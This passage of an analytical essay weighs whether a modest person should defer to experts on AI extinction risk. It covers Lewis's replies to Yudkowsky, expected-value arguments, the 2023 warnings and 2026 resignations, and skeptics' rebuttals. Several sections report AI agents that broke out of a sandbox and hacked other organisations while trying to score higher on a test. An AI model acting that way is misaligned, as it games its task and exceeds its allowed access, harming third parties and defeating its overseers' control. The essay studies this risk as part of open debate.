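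The historical examples are the weakest part of this argument, because nobody keeps a list of the experts who said "fifty years" and were right. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He argues that experts sound equally confident in both cases, so their confidence is poor evidence. The survey by Grace and colleagues supports him better. When they asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. When they asked other respondents about every task instead of every occupation, the figure was 44 years. The forecasts can't rest on much of a model if a slight change in wording moves them by 77 years.

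But the essay is mainly about when AGI will come, and someone could accept all of it and still expect AGI to be harmless. It also counts against being sure that AGI is near, since Yudkowsky says hardly anyone can predict the timing of such things more than a year or two ahead. It gives a modest person good reason to stop being reassured by researchers' calm, but no particular probability of extinction to believe instead.

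### Lewis's replies

Yudkowsky's case depends on outsiders being able to tell which professions they could outperform, and Lewis doubts that they can. Lewis argues that showing experts are biased does not show that their critic does better, because the critic may have the same bias or an equivalent one. AI researchers had an interest in believing that their work was harmless, but MIRI's income depended on donors who believed it was dangerous, so an outsider could discount both sides for the same reason. A biased profession can also still be more reliable than its critics. Drug companies want trials that favour their products, but it is easier to get a favourable trial from a drug that works, so even their research tends to favour drugs that work.

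If a critic discredited the whole profession, Lewis would look for the next best judges, such as intelligent people elsewhere who had thought hard about the question. If they were unconvinced too, the critic would have to explain why they were also wrong. Lewis notes that most crackpots have a story about why the mainstream rejects them. *Book review* (2017), a review of Yudkowsky's book, similarly holds that people who claim to detect failing institutions should have decent evidence that they are above average.

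Yudkowsky could answer that he had such evidence, since he had been right before when most people were wrong. Lewis compares people with this reputation to venture capitalists, who back many companies knowing that most will fail. The best contrarians' bold guesses come true more often than chance, but less than half the time. Some of their success is also luck. If a thousand people each back five unpopular ideas, and each idea has a 10 percent chance of being right, about eight or nine people will be right at least three times out of five and look like brilliant contrarians in hindsight.

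So a modest person should lose some confidence in the consensus when a good contrarian attacks it, but should not switch sides. The contrarian should do the same, and treat their own idea as worth investigating but probably wrong. Lewis admits that modesty does worse whenever the contrarian is right, but he thinks it does better overall because contrarians are usually wrong.

This is a strong reply to anyone who was sure of disaster. It gives much less support to people who dismissed the risk, because a warning of extinction deserves attention even if its chance of being right is well below half. If a contrarian with Lewis's kind of record has a one in five chance of being right about a catastrophe, the sensible response is to investigate urgently. Lewis himself did not dismiss the risk. In the online discussion of his essay, he called AI the rationalists' one big win, though that judgment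 depends on how one scores the early believers.

### Deciding who is a peer

Lewis's rule requires a person to know who their peers and superiors are before counting their opinions. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had long worked on AI risk, replied that this takes a great deal of information, and that one often has to look into the arguments to get it. If many physicists accept an interpretation of quantum mechanics and many reject it, a newcomer who finds the case for it convincing has to find out what the others say, and whether they claim to know something the newcomer has missed, before judging how much the disagreement should count.

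By this standard, people can rely on their own judgement only on subjects where they have done enough work. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done enough to take a side on quantum mechanics but not on nutrition, where he had endorsed an unorthodox theory of obesity. Shulman credited him with some striking successes, but thought he expected institutions to fail more often than they do.

This reasoning could also become an excuse for dismissing experts. Another participant in the discussion told Lewis that AI researchers' arguments against the risk had seemed very weak, and proposed no longer counting them as peers on the subject because they disagreed. Lewis answered with the example of a crank who thinks there are no more real numbers than whole numbers, learns that mathematicians disagree, and decides that mathematicians are fools. Lewis was willing to move toward the skeptical researchers'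 view even if their arguments didn't seem to justify it.

Shulman's approach avoids this trap if a person discounts experts for something other than their conclusion, such as not having engaged with the argument. For example, Oren Etzioni's reassurance that a smarter computer would not start choosing its own goals does not answer Bostrom's worry about machines that relentlessly pursue the goals their makers gave them. Andrew Ng's belief that human-level AI would need new ideas about learning, by contrast, drew on what he knew best. Someone who looked into the arguments in 2015 could reasonably have given Ng a lot of weight on when powerful AI would arrive and Etzioni much less on whether it would be safe.

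Lewis comes close to accepting this. He describes astronomers who thought space travel infeasible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it required, but were not experts on whether anyone could produce it. He suggests that a person might work out for themselves which considerations matter to a question, then defer to the right specialists on each. The first step already takes a fair amount of independent judgement.

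Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later directed large grants to AI safety, argued in 2021 that no established field studied when AI might transform the world or what would happen if it did. AI researchers knew how to build systems, which is a different skill from forecasting, and the few people who worked on the forecasts were not a profession with agreed methods. On this view, there were hardly any relevant experts for the early believers to contradict.

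Lewis allows for gaps like this. He notes that public health experts know a great deal about smoking but usually much less about nicotine on its own. He advises someone working in such a gap to imagine many equally reasonable people studying the question and ask whether they would agree. He does this with his own work and ends up less confident in it. So if Karnofsky is right, a modest person loses the main reason for putting the risk near zero, but that doesn't give them a reason to put it near 100 percent.

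### Working on a risk one doubts

Someone could also have agreed with Lewis about what to believe and still spent a career on AI risk, since he does not object to people working on theories they privately doubt. He quotes Sumner, who argues for his own theories of the economy as a "worker ant" nudging his profession toward the truth, but says that as dictator he should carry out the policy most economists favour. An AI safety researcher with the same attitude could work on alignment for years without wanting to impose drastic restrictions based on their own argument. Lewis wonders, however, whether many people can devote their lives to an idea they think is probably wrong, and suspects that good researchers may need some overconfidence.

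Even a low credence in extinction can justify a lot of work, even if the researcher learns nothing new. Suppose a programmer reads the arguments and puts the risk at 20 percent on her own judgment, then defers to calmer experts and settles on 1 percent all things considered. In a world of 8 billion people, that 1 percent means 80 million expected deaths. If a $100 million research programme would remove one thousandth of the risk, lowering it from 1 percent to 0.999 percent, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. The best global health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life, so the programme would save lives more cheaply in expectation, even though she thinks there is a 99 percent chance that extinction would not have happened anyway.

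The result depends as much on what the research achieves as on the credence. If the programme removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, each life would cost $12,500, and she should give to the health charities instead. The research might also backfire, for instance by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. If it had a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by the original amount and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit would be a fifth as large and each life would cost $6,250. Nobody in 2015 had good evidence for any of these figures. Someone who found the extinction argument plausible could still reasonably have doubted that anyone knew how to help.

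A common objection is that multiplying small probabilities by vast stakes can justify anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion lives in return. However little you believe him, he can promise so many lives that, by this reasoning, you should hand it over. Counting the people who might live in the future brings AI risk closer to this case, because there could be so many of them that even a one in a trillion chance of saving them would outweigh any ordinary good deed. Nobody can tell a one in a trillion chance from a one in a quadrillion chance, so the answer would depend on a number that was more or less made up.

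The programmer's sum works without numbers like that, because it counts only people now alive and uses a probability of 1 percent. People often act on smaller probabilities, as when they insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. Yudkowsky also rejects the argument from tiny probabilities. When the critic in his dialogue asks whether he would call a project so important that it was worthwhile even with a 0.0001 percent chance of success, he replies that he never says that. He thought the danger was likely, so he didn't need such an argument.

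The objection is harder to answer when one person asks what difference they would make. If the $100 million pays 500 researchers for a year, each has on average about a one in 50 million chance of being the person who prevents extinction. If all 500 refused on principle to act on chances that small, none would take part, even though their combined work would be worthwhile. It seems better to judge the programme as a whole, as one would a vaccine trial in which no single volunteer is likely to matter.

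Shulman once raised a version of the objection with Lewis, who gives a 10 percent credence to the existence of God. Shulman suggested that Lewis should therefore perhaps be doing theological research in the hope of finding some way to obtain infinite value. Lewis replied that a modest person should also defer about what to do if God exists, and that virtually no believers recommend such research. By contrast, most people who took AI extinction risk seriously did recommend working on it, so a modest person with a 1 percent credence could have deferred to them about what to do while still thinking they were probably wrong about the danger.

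## The modest case for concern after the warnings of 2023

In 2017 an Econlib reader named Gordon wrote that he would be concerned about AI once the people working in the field were. In 2023 some of the most eminent people in the field said they were concerned. Over the next three years the warnings became more specific and increasingly came from inside the leading AI companies.

### The warnings of 2023

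The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on March 22, 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people signed, and The Decoder named Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and three DeepMind researchers among them. The letter does not use the word "extinction". It warns of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. People with different fears could therefore sign it, and a signature showed little more than a belief that development was going too fast.

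Geoffrey Hinton did not sign, because he still worked for Google and did not want to criticise it or its competitors until he had left. When CBS News asked him that March about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*). In early May he announced that he had resigned so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he told an interviewer, "I have suddenly switched my views" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The latest language models had persuaded him that artificial networks might in some ways work better than the brain.

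On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Bengio, whom the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes as the two most cited computer scientists. Among the leading AI companies, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei) signed, but no leader of Meta did. Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed.

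Bengio and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft both signed, though in 2015 Bengio had complained of "fear-mongering" and Horvitz had said he did not think humans would lose control of AI. Bill Gates also signed, so he now agreed with one of the researchers whom *Popular Science* had quoted against him.

That October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence in a speech (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He told his audience not to lose sleep over extinction and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But when so many of the biggest AI developers were warning of such risks, he said, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". Sunak deferred to these warnings without claiming to have judged the technical arguments himself, and concluded that he should act on a danger he considered uncertain and unlikely.

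A week later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They affirmed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They did not mention extinction and were more specific about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

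### The warnings from inside the companies

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked on safety there, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell went beyond calling for a pause and signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

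In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had broken out of a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then checked its own models and found that they had broken into three organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. On July 28 employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories.

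Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade was above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Other researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted similar warnings that week, as did Paul Christiano, who no longer thought the danger was distant.

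### Why the skeptics now owe an explanation

A modest person can take these warnings into account without changing their method. After May 2023, anyone who put the risk near zero had to believe that Hinton, Bengio, the heads of three leading companies, and Russell and Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook, were seriously wrong about their own subject.

The people who issued the warnings may have gone wrong. But Lewis's demand on contrarians now applies to those who dismiss the warnings. They have to explain how such people went wrong, and why they themselves would be less likely to make the same kind of mistake.

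Skeptics can't dismiss the warnings just by replying that other experts disagree. Andrew Ng, who had compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, was still unpersuaded in June 2023, but he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that the signatories included AI scientists he really respected. When able people are split like this, Lewis's rule is to have little confidence in any answer, and putting the risk at one in ten thousand is very confident. Skeptics have other arguments, such as that knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to forecast its effects, and some of these may succeed. But they now have to make those arguments, because they can no longer rely on the claim that the people who build AI aren't worried.

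This demand applies only to people who are confident that the risk is negligible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and wants governments to work on it agrees with the statement.

The same argument applies to the pessimists. Anyone who is 95 percent sure of extinction disagrees with Hinton and with most of the other signatories who have given a probability, and still has to explain why those people are too optimistic.

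### Whether the signatories spoke against their interest

People seldom invent claims that harm them, so a warning is more believable when the speaker loses something by giving it. Hinton gave up a senior job, though the lost pay probably mattered little to him, since Google had once paid $44 million for a company he started with two students. He also told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and warned that the research he was famous for might end in disaster, which few scientists would want to believe. Bengio also had to contradict what he had told journalists eight years before.

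The executives' motives are harder to judge. On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the regulations industry leaders wanted would strengthen those leaders' own power. Rules against rogue AI could be expensive to follow, and established companies can usually afford the expense better than new ones. Saying that a product might end the world can also make it sound worth investing in. But a company that calls its own product potentially lethal invites lawsuits and hostile laws.

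Meta also sold itself to investors as a leader in AI, so if talk of extinction were simply good advertising, its executives should have wanted to join in. They did not sign, which is some evidence against that explanation. But Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download and adapt, and strict rules would have threatened that strategy more than OpenAI's. A cynic can therefore explain both companies' behaviour by self-interest, and a modest person should give little weight to the executives on either side.

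The executives' later actions are ambiguous too. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the best-known supporters of the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei are not among them. All three had signed a warning in 2023, which committed them to nothing. Perhaps they did not believe it. They may also have believed it and thought that a less careful competitor would build superintelligence if they stopped. After the July 2026 break-in, Altman said that the industry might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An executive could have said this while continuing to build, whether or not he was sincere.

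Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. By resigning, he gave up those shares and any reason to inflate the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could in theory have gained from the publicity, but he had just accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which someone trying to raise its share price would be unlikely to do.

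Most of the colleagues who supported him risked less. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of surviving. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asks whether people like Thomas will do this when Anthropic sells shares to the public. That is a fair question, but someone can break such a promise and still be afraid.

The companies' stock market filings will not settle the question of belief either. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public that September, and Fortune (2026) noted that each would have to disclose its risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. Lawyers tend to list even remote dangers in these filings because investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk. A paragraph on human extinction would therefore reflect caution about lawsuits at least as much as belief.

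Companies also had ways to keep worried employees quiet. In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. Coxon said that senior people sounded more frightened in private than in the press. If so, counting only public statements would have underestimated how many insiders were afraid. But Coxon could describe only the people he knew. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, but nobody had checked either man's impression by counting.

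### How independent they were

A thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate investigations. In a simple model that treats each judgement as a noisy measurement, the errors partly cancel only if they differ from person to person. If the errors of every pair of people have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* judgements is as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred signatories are equivalent to about two independent judges, and so are a thousand. Even with a correlation of 0.2, a hundred are equivalent to only about five.

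Nobody has measured how correlated the signatories' views were, but they had a lot in common. Sutskever was Hinton's student, and Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award for related work. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. The signatories had largely read the same arguments and were watching the same systems improve. If those arguments have a flaw, many of them probably missed it.

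Hinton seems to have relied more on his own expertise than most people could. He compared language models with what he knew about brains and learning, and decided that the models might be the better learners. He is one of the best judges in the world of whether machines will surpass people. He went on to argue that such machines might kill everyone, but his work on neural networks gives him less authority on that question.

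The insiders who supported Coxon had a different advantage, which was that they worked with models the public had not seen. Axios therefore considered it reckless to ignore them. But Hubinger and Marks worked on safety at the same company, whose founders had left OpenAI to build a more careful rival. The company attracted people who already thought AI was dangerous, and it paid some of them to look for the danger. Agreement between Hubinger and Marks is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between, say, a robotics professor in Japan and an engineer at Meta who had never met.

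Statements like these are also meant to influence what other people say. According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aimed to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously. This was a sensible response to the problem in Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay, where everybody stays calm because everybody else looks calm. Researchers who had privately worried for years could now say so without looking foolish, but others could have signed mostly because Hinton had. Their signatures would mainly repeat his opinion rather than add a new one, and the list doesn't show which signatures these are.

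Governments added even less independent evidence. Sunak based his speech on the experts' statement, so counting him as well as the scientists would count the scientists twice. The Bletchley Declaration is useful evidence that countries with very different interests could agree on a warning, but diplomats did not discover the danger independently.

Popularity can also make a warning look better supported than it is. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Leike's comparable post in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's had about one million when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to timing, because many Americans had since turned against the data centres that AI companies were building. He also describes what the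 economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it and so is repeated more often. Because a cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, the size of Coxon's audience gives no reason to believe him more than Leike or Sharma, though Hubinger's public agreement might.

### What the 2023 statement leaves out

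The statement contains no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it as readily as Dan Hendrycks, who put it above 80 percent. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't narrow that range, since the signatories compared the risks' priority, not their likelihood. Governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war even though most people do not expect one, and few experts think even a large one would kill every human.

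The 2023 statement also contains no date. Someone who still expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, as most of Etzioni's respondents did in 2016, could have signed because they thought the preparations would take decades. Coxon and Hubinger made much stronger claims when they spoke of the end of the decade and the next ten years. A modest person should not count the 2023 signatories as endorsing those dates.

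The lack of a mechanism is in some ways a bigger problem. One signatory might fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, while another fears that an AI will pursue its own goals and remove the people in its way. The first might want to keep models in the hands of a few companies, while the second wants those companies to stop. If each also finds the other's scenario far-fetched, no single account of how extinction would happen has the support of both. A detailed statement would have shown how many experts believed each account, but fewer would have signed it.

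At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not think AI posed a literal risk of extinction, and he was surprised by headlines saying that it might cause extinction. He wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had understood the sentence to mean that AI was like pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". Perhaps few others read it that way, but the list records only signatories' names and positions, so it cannot show how many did.

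A signed statement also cannot show how many people declined to sign. Hundreds of experts signed in 2023 and more than a thousand company employees signed in July 2026, but their fields and workforces were many times larger. Some of those who didn't sign disagreed, while others were busy or never saw the request. Surveys give a better idea of what the whole group thinks, although the results depend heavily on the question and on who replies, as in Etzioni's poll.

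### How far the warnings should move someone

Even people who trust the signatories very little should find it hard to keep their credence in extinction near zero. Suppose a skeptic's own reading of the arguments supports a risk of 0.01 percent. She thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the worried researchers understand the matter better than she does, in which case the risk is 10 percent. Her all-things-considered credence should then be 0.05 × 10 percent plus 0.95 × 0.01 percent, or about 0.5 percent. That is still low, but fifty times her original figure. To stay below 0.02 percent, she would have to be about 99.9 percent sure that they don't understand the matter better than she does.

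The warnings give much less support to a high credence. Suppose someone who had read the surveys before 2023 put the risk at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If warnings like those of 2023 were twice as likely in a world where AI was going to cause extinction as in one where it was not, the odds would double to 2 to 19, and the credence would rise to between 9 and 10 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the warnings would have to be 171 times as likely. That is implausible, because eminent scientists could easily become alarmed about a technology that people later learn to control, perhaps because of that alarm.

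Readers of MIRI's *The Problem* could miss this difference. *The Problem* quotes the 2023 statement, points out that the three most cited living AI scientists signed it, and gives MIRI leadership's estimate that extinction is more than 90 percent likely unless governments act aggressively. MIRI needs its technical arguments for that figure, because the signatures don't support it. Hinton is one of the three scientists, and the lower of the two figures quoted from him is a 10 percent chance within 20 years. On the BBC in September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, he again called 10 percent a reasonable estimate.

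People who had followed the surveys would have learned less from the 2023 statement than people who had relied on newspapers. They already knew that many AI researchers gave extinction a chance of a few percent, so the main news was that some of the field's most respected members were now worried enough to say so. The break-ins of July 2026 were a different kind of evidence, because outsiders could learn what the AI agents had done without trusting anyone's fears. The break-ins showed that companies could lose control of their models for days. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and it takes further arguments to conclude from this that AI could cause human extinction.

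## How skeptics answer the charge that they are now the contrarians

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. After the July break-ins and Jacob Coxon's resignation, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Skeptics like him now have to say what is wrong with the warnings. LeCun thinks the alarmed experts misunderstand AI. Other skeptics think nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, or that the warnings ignore how slowly institutions change.

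### The claim that the alarmed experts are wrong

LeCun defended his view in June 2023, three weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, at a sold-out debate in Toronto described in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped lead the call for a pause, argued for it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion at the start, and according to The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023), only 3 percent had changed their minds by the end.

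Before the debate, LeCun told its host, Rudyard Griffiths, that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem". He said nobody had yet invented a design that would reach human-level intelligence, so asking how to make one safe was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He expected engineers to reach that level gradually, starting with systems less intelligent than people. They would run these in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and could switch them off. If they couldn't make a more powerful version safe, they wouldn't build it, just as engineers in the 1950s gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

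He also denied that an intelligent machine would want power. He said chimpanzees and baboons try to dominate one another because they evolved in hierarchical groups, but orangutans have no such desire, and people could build machines without it. Tegmark told Griffiths that a machine could be lethal without wanting to dominate anyone. People have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money, without particularly wanting to harm the animals.

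The July 2026 break-ins were a small test of this disagreement. OpenAI's agents were seeking a higher test score, not power, but they still broke out of their sandbox. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right, but this is hardly reassuring, because in 2023 he had counted on sandboxes to keep early systems safe, and Tegmark feared a machine that pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. Engineers also made jets safe partly by studying crashes. The analogy holds for AI only as long as its failures are small enough to learn from, as the July break-ins were.

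Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the debaters were partly talking past each other. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), he points out that LeCun denied the risk because he thought people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Similarly, someone could say that fires don't threaten whole cities, or that they would without fire departments. The real disagreement was about how hard the problem is. LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution but had not built it, "so we don't know if it works". Moments later he said he had a solution and was therefore not worried, which is more confidence than an untested idea justifies.

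LeCun's calm also depends on a technical forecast. He told Griffiths that large language models would be "intrinsically unsafe" if they ever reached human-level intelligence, but he thought they lacked essential components and bet that better designs would replace them within five years. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he still called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul in October 2026. He said there that progress would come gradually in many separate fields, and that today's AI merely replays human knowledge except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. LeCun's conclusion is reasonable if language models stall, but otherwise his own description of them as intrinsically unsafe is a reason to worry.

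Byrnes reports that Mitchell opened and closed her case in the debate by calling talk of extinction a dangerous distraction from problems such as misinformation and bias. A critic in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x risk*, an online discussion, recalls that she treated it as "ungrounded speculation". Byrnes replied that, by the logic of the distraction argument, climate change is a distraction from obesity. He accepted that money and careers are limited, but argued that how to use them depends on whether the chance of extinction is more like 10 percent or next to nothing. Calling the subject a distraction assumes, without showing, that the chance is tiny.

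By 2026 Mitchell was arguing more directly that the warnings were mistaken. In an interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said that science fiction had primed people to take extreme scenarios too seriously and that some of what the more famous voices said was "just wrong". She objected to descriptions of AI systems as sentient, devious or scheming because politicians were starting to believe them and base policy on them. She also doubted that language models yet had the internal models of the world that people use to deal with new situations.

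Mitchell's research gives her a reason for caution. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that scientists lack adequate methods to measure. She wants them to adapt the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, and she cites the warning example of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The example is a reason to be slow to attribute human motives to a chatbot. But without good measurements, people can underestimate a machine as easily as they overestimate it. Mitchell told Riley that the polarisation among AI researchers shows how uncertain the field is. That uncertainty also makes it harder to be sure that the famous voices are wrong.

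LeCun and Mitchell are both being immodest, since they trust their own reading of the arguments over that of equally eminent colleagues. They are experts themselves, so they have more right to do this than most people. A layperson who sides with them still has to justify choosing them over Hinton and Bengio. If the layperson takes Hinton's estimate as 10 percent, Bengio's as 20 percent and LeCun's as zero, giving all three equal weight yields 10 percent. To get below 1 percent, the layperson would have to give LeCun more than 93 percent of the weight, with the rest split evenly between Hinton and Bengio.

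One way to justify this would be to show that something has distorted the other experts' judgement. LeCun blames effective altruism, which he told Forlini was "super toxic" and had made people in AI labs paranoid. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, gives other explanations in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He considers the young people who resign naive and eager for attention. He also suspects that the companies want to be able to tell shareholders they missed a target because they were saving humanity.

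These explanations have the weakness Lewis identified, because a critic who alleges bias may be biased too. LeCun has his own AI company, and he told Forlini that talk of extinction was bad for the industry. Jordan says that people who resign already have their stock options, but that was not true of Coxon's shares in Anthropic. Yudkowsky had long advised people to examine a profession's incentives before trusting it. LeCun and Jordan now examine the AI companies' incentives, so they can hardly object when others examine theirs.

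Jordan's attack on Hinton's reasoning is more useful. He tells Cerf that Hinton believes scientists have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. On this account, they could then make any number of copies and combine what each one learns, and the result would grow exponentially into superintelligence. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. If he could show that one of them fails, others would have a reason to discount Hinton regardless of anyone's motives. But Hinton is an authority on how brains and neural networks learn, so a layperson can't settle the matter by taking Jordan's word for it.

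### Whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction

A skeptic can avoid choosing between experts by arguing that none of them is an expert on extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this approach two days after Coxon resigned. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that Coxon could report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking, but says that some of Coxon's other claims were outside his expertise. Yet Marcus also assures readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, which is itself a confident forecast.

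Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more general argument in 2024. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to someone who doubted it. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

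A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the closest equivalents are estimates of how much computing power would match a human brain. These are much less reliable, and they don't address loss of control.

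The remaining possibility is to trust forecasters who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor object that someone who is good at predicting elections may be no good at predicting AI extinction. They also argue that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for a standard scoring rule to show reliably that this forecaster is worse.

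The number is so large because the two forecasters get different questions, and the questions mix unlikely events with ordinary ones. This makes the problem look harder than it is. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated long shots a 1 percent chance, when the true chance is one in a million. If 1 percent were right, about three of them should happen, and there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none did. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose a forecaster who exaggerates this badly. They still would not show whether the forecaster exaggerates the risk of AI extinction in particular, so the lack of similar past cases remains the main difficulty.

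Forecasters are left with their own judgement, which varies enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled generalist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The higher estimates among the AI experts were still at least a hundred times the lower ones among the generalists. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high overall, partly because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They say there are also reasons forecasters might go too low, but set these aside. They think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

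Katja Grace answers this kind of criticism in her AI Impacts FAQ. She argues that governments deciding whether to rush a technology or regulate it carefully have to guess the size of its benefits and harms, even if nobody writes down a number. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide. She also calls the survey figures rough estimates, and would often rather people responded with urgent further analysis than acted on the exact numbers.

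A decision can imply a probability, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that delaying the most powerful models by a year would cause a million deaths by slowing medical progress, but would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if the risk were above 1.25 percent. Officials who believed these figures and still refused the delay would be acting as if the risk were lower.

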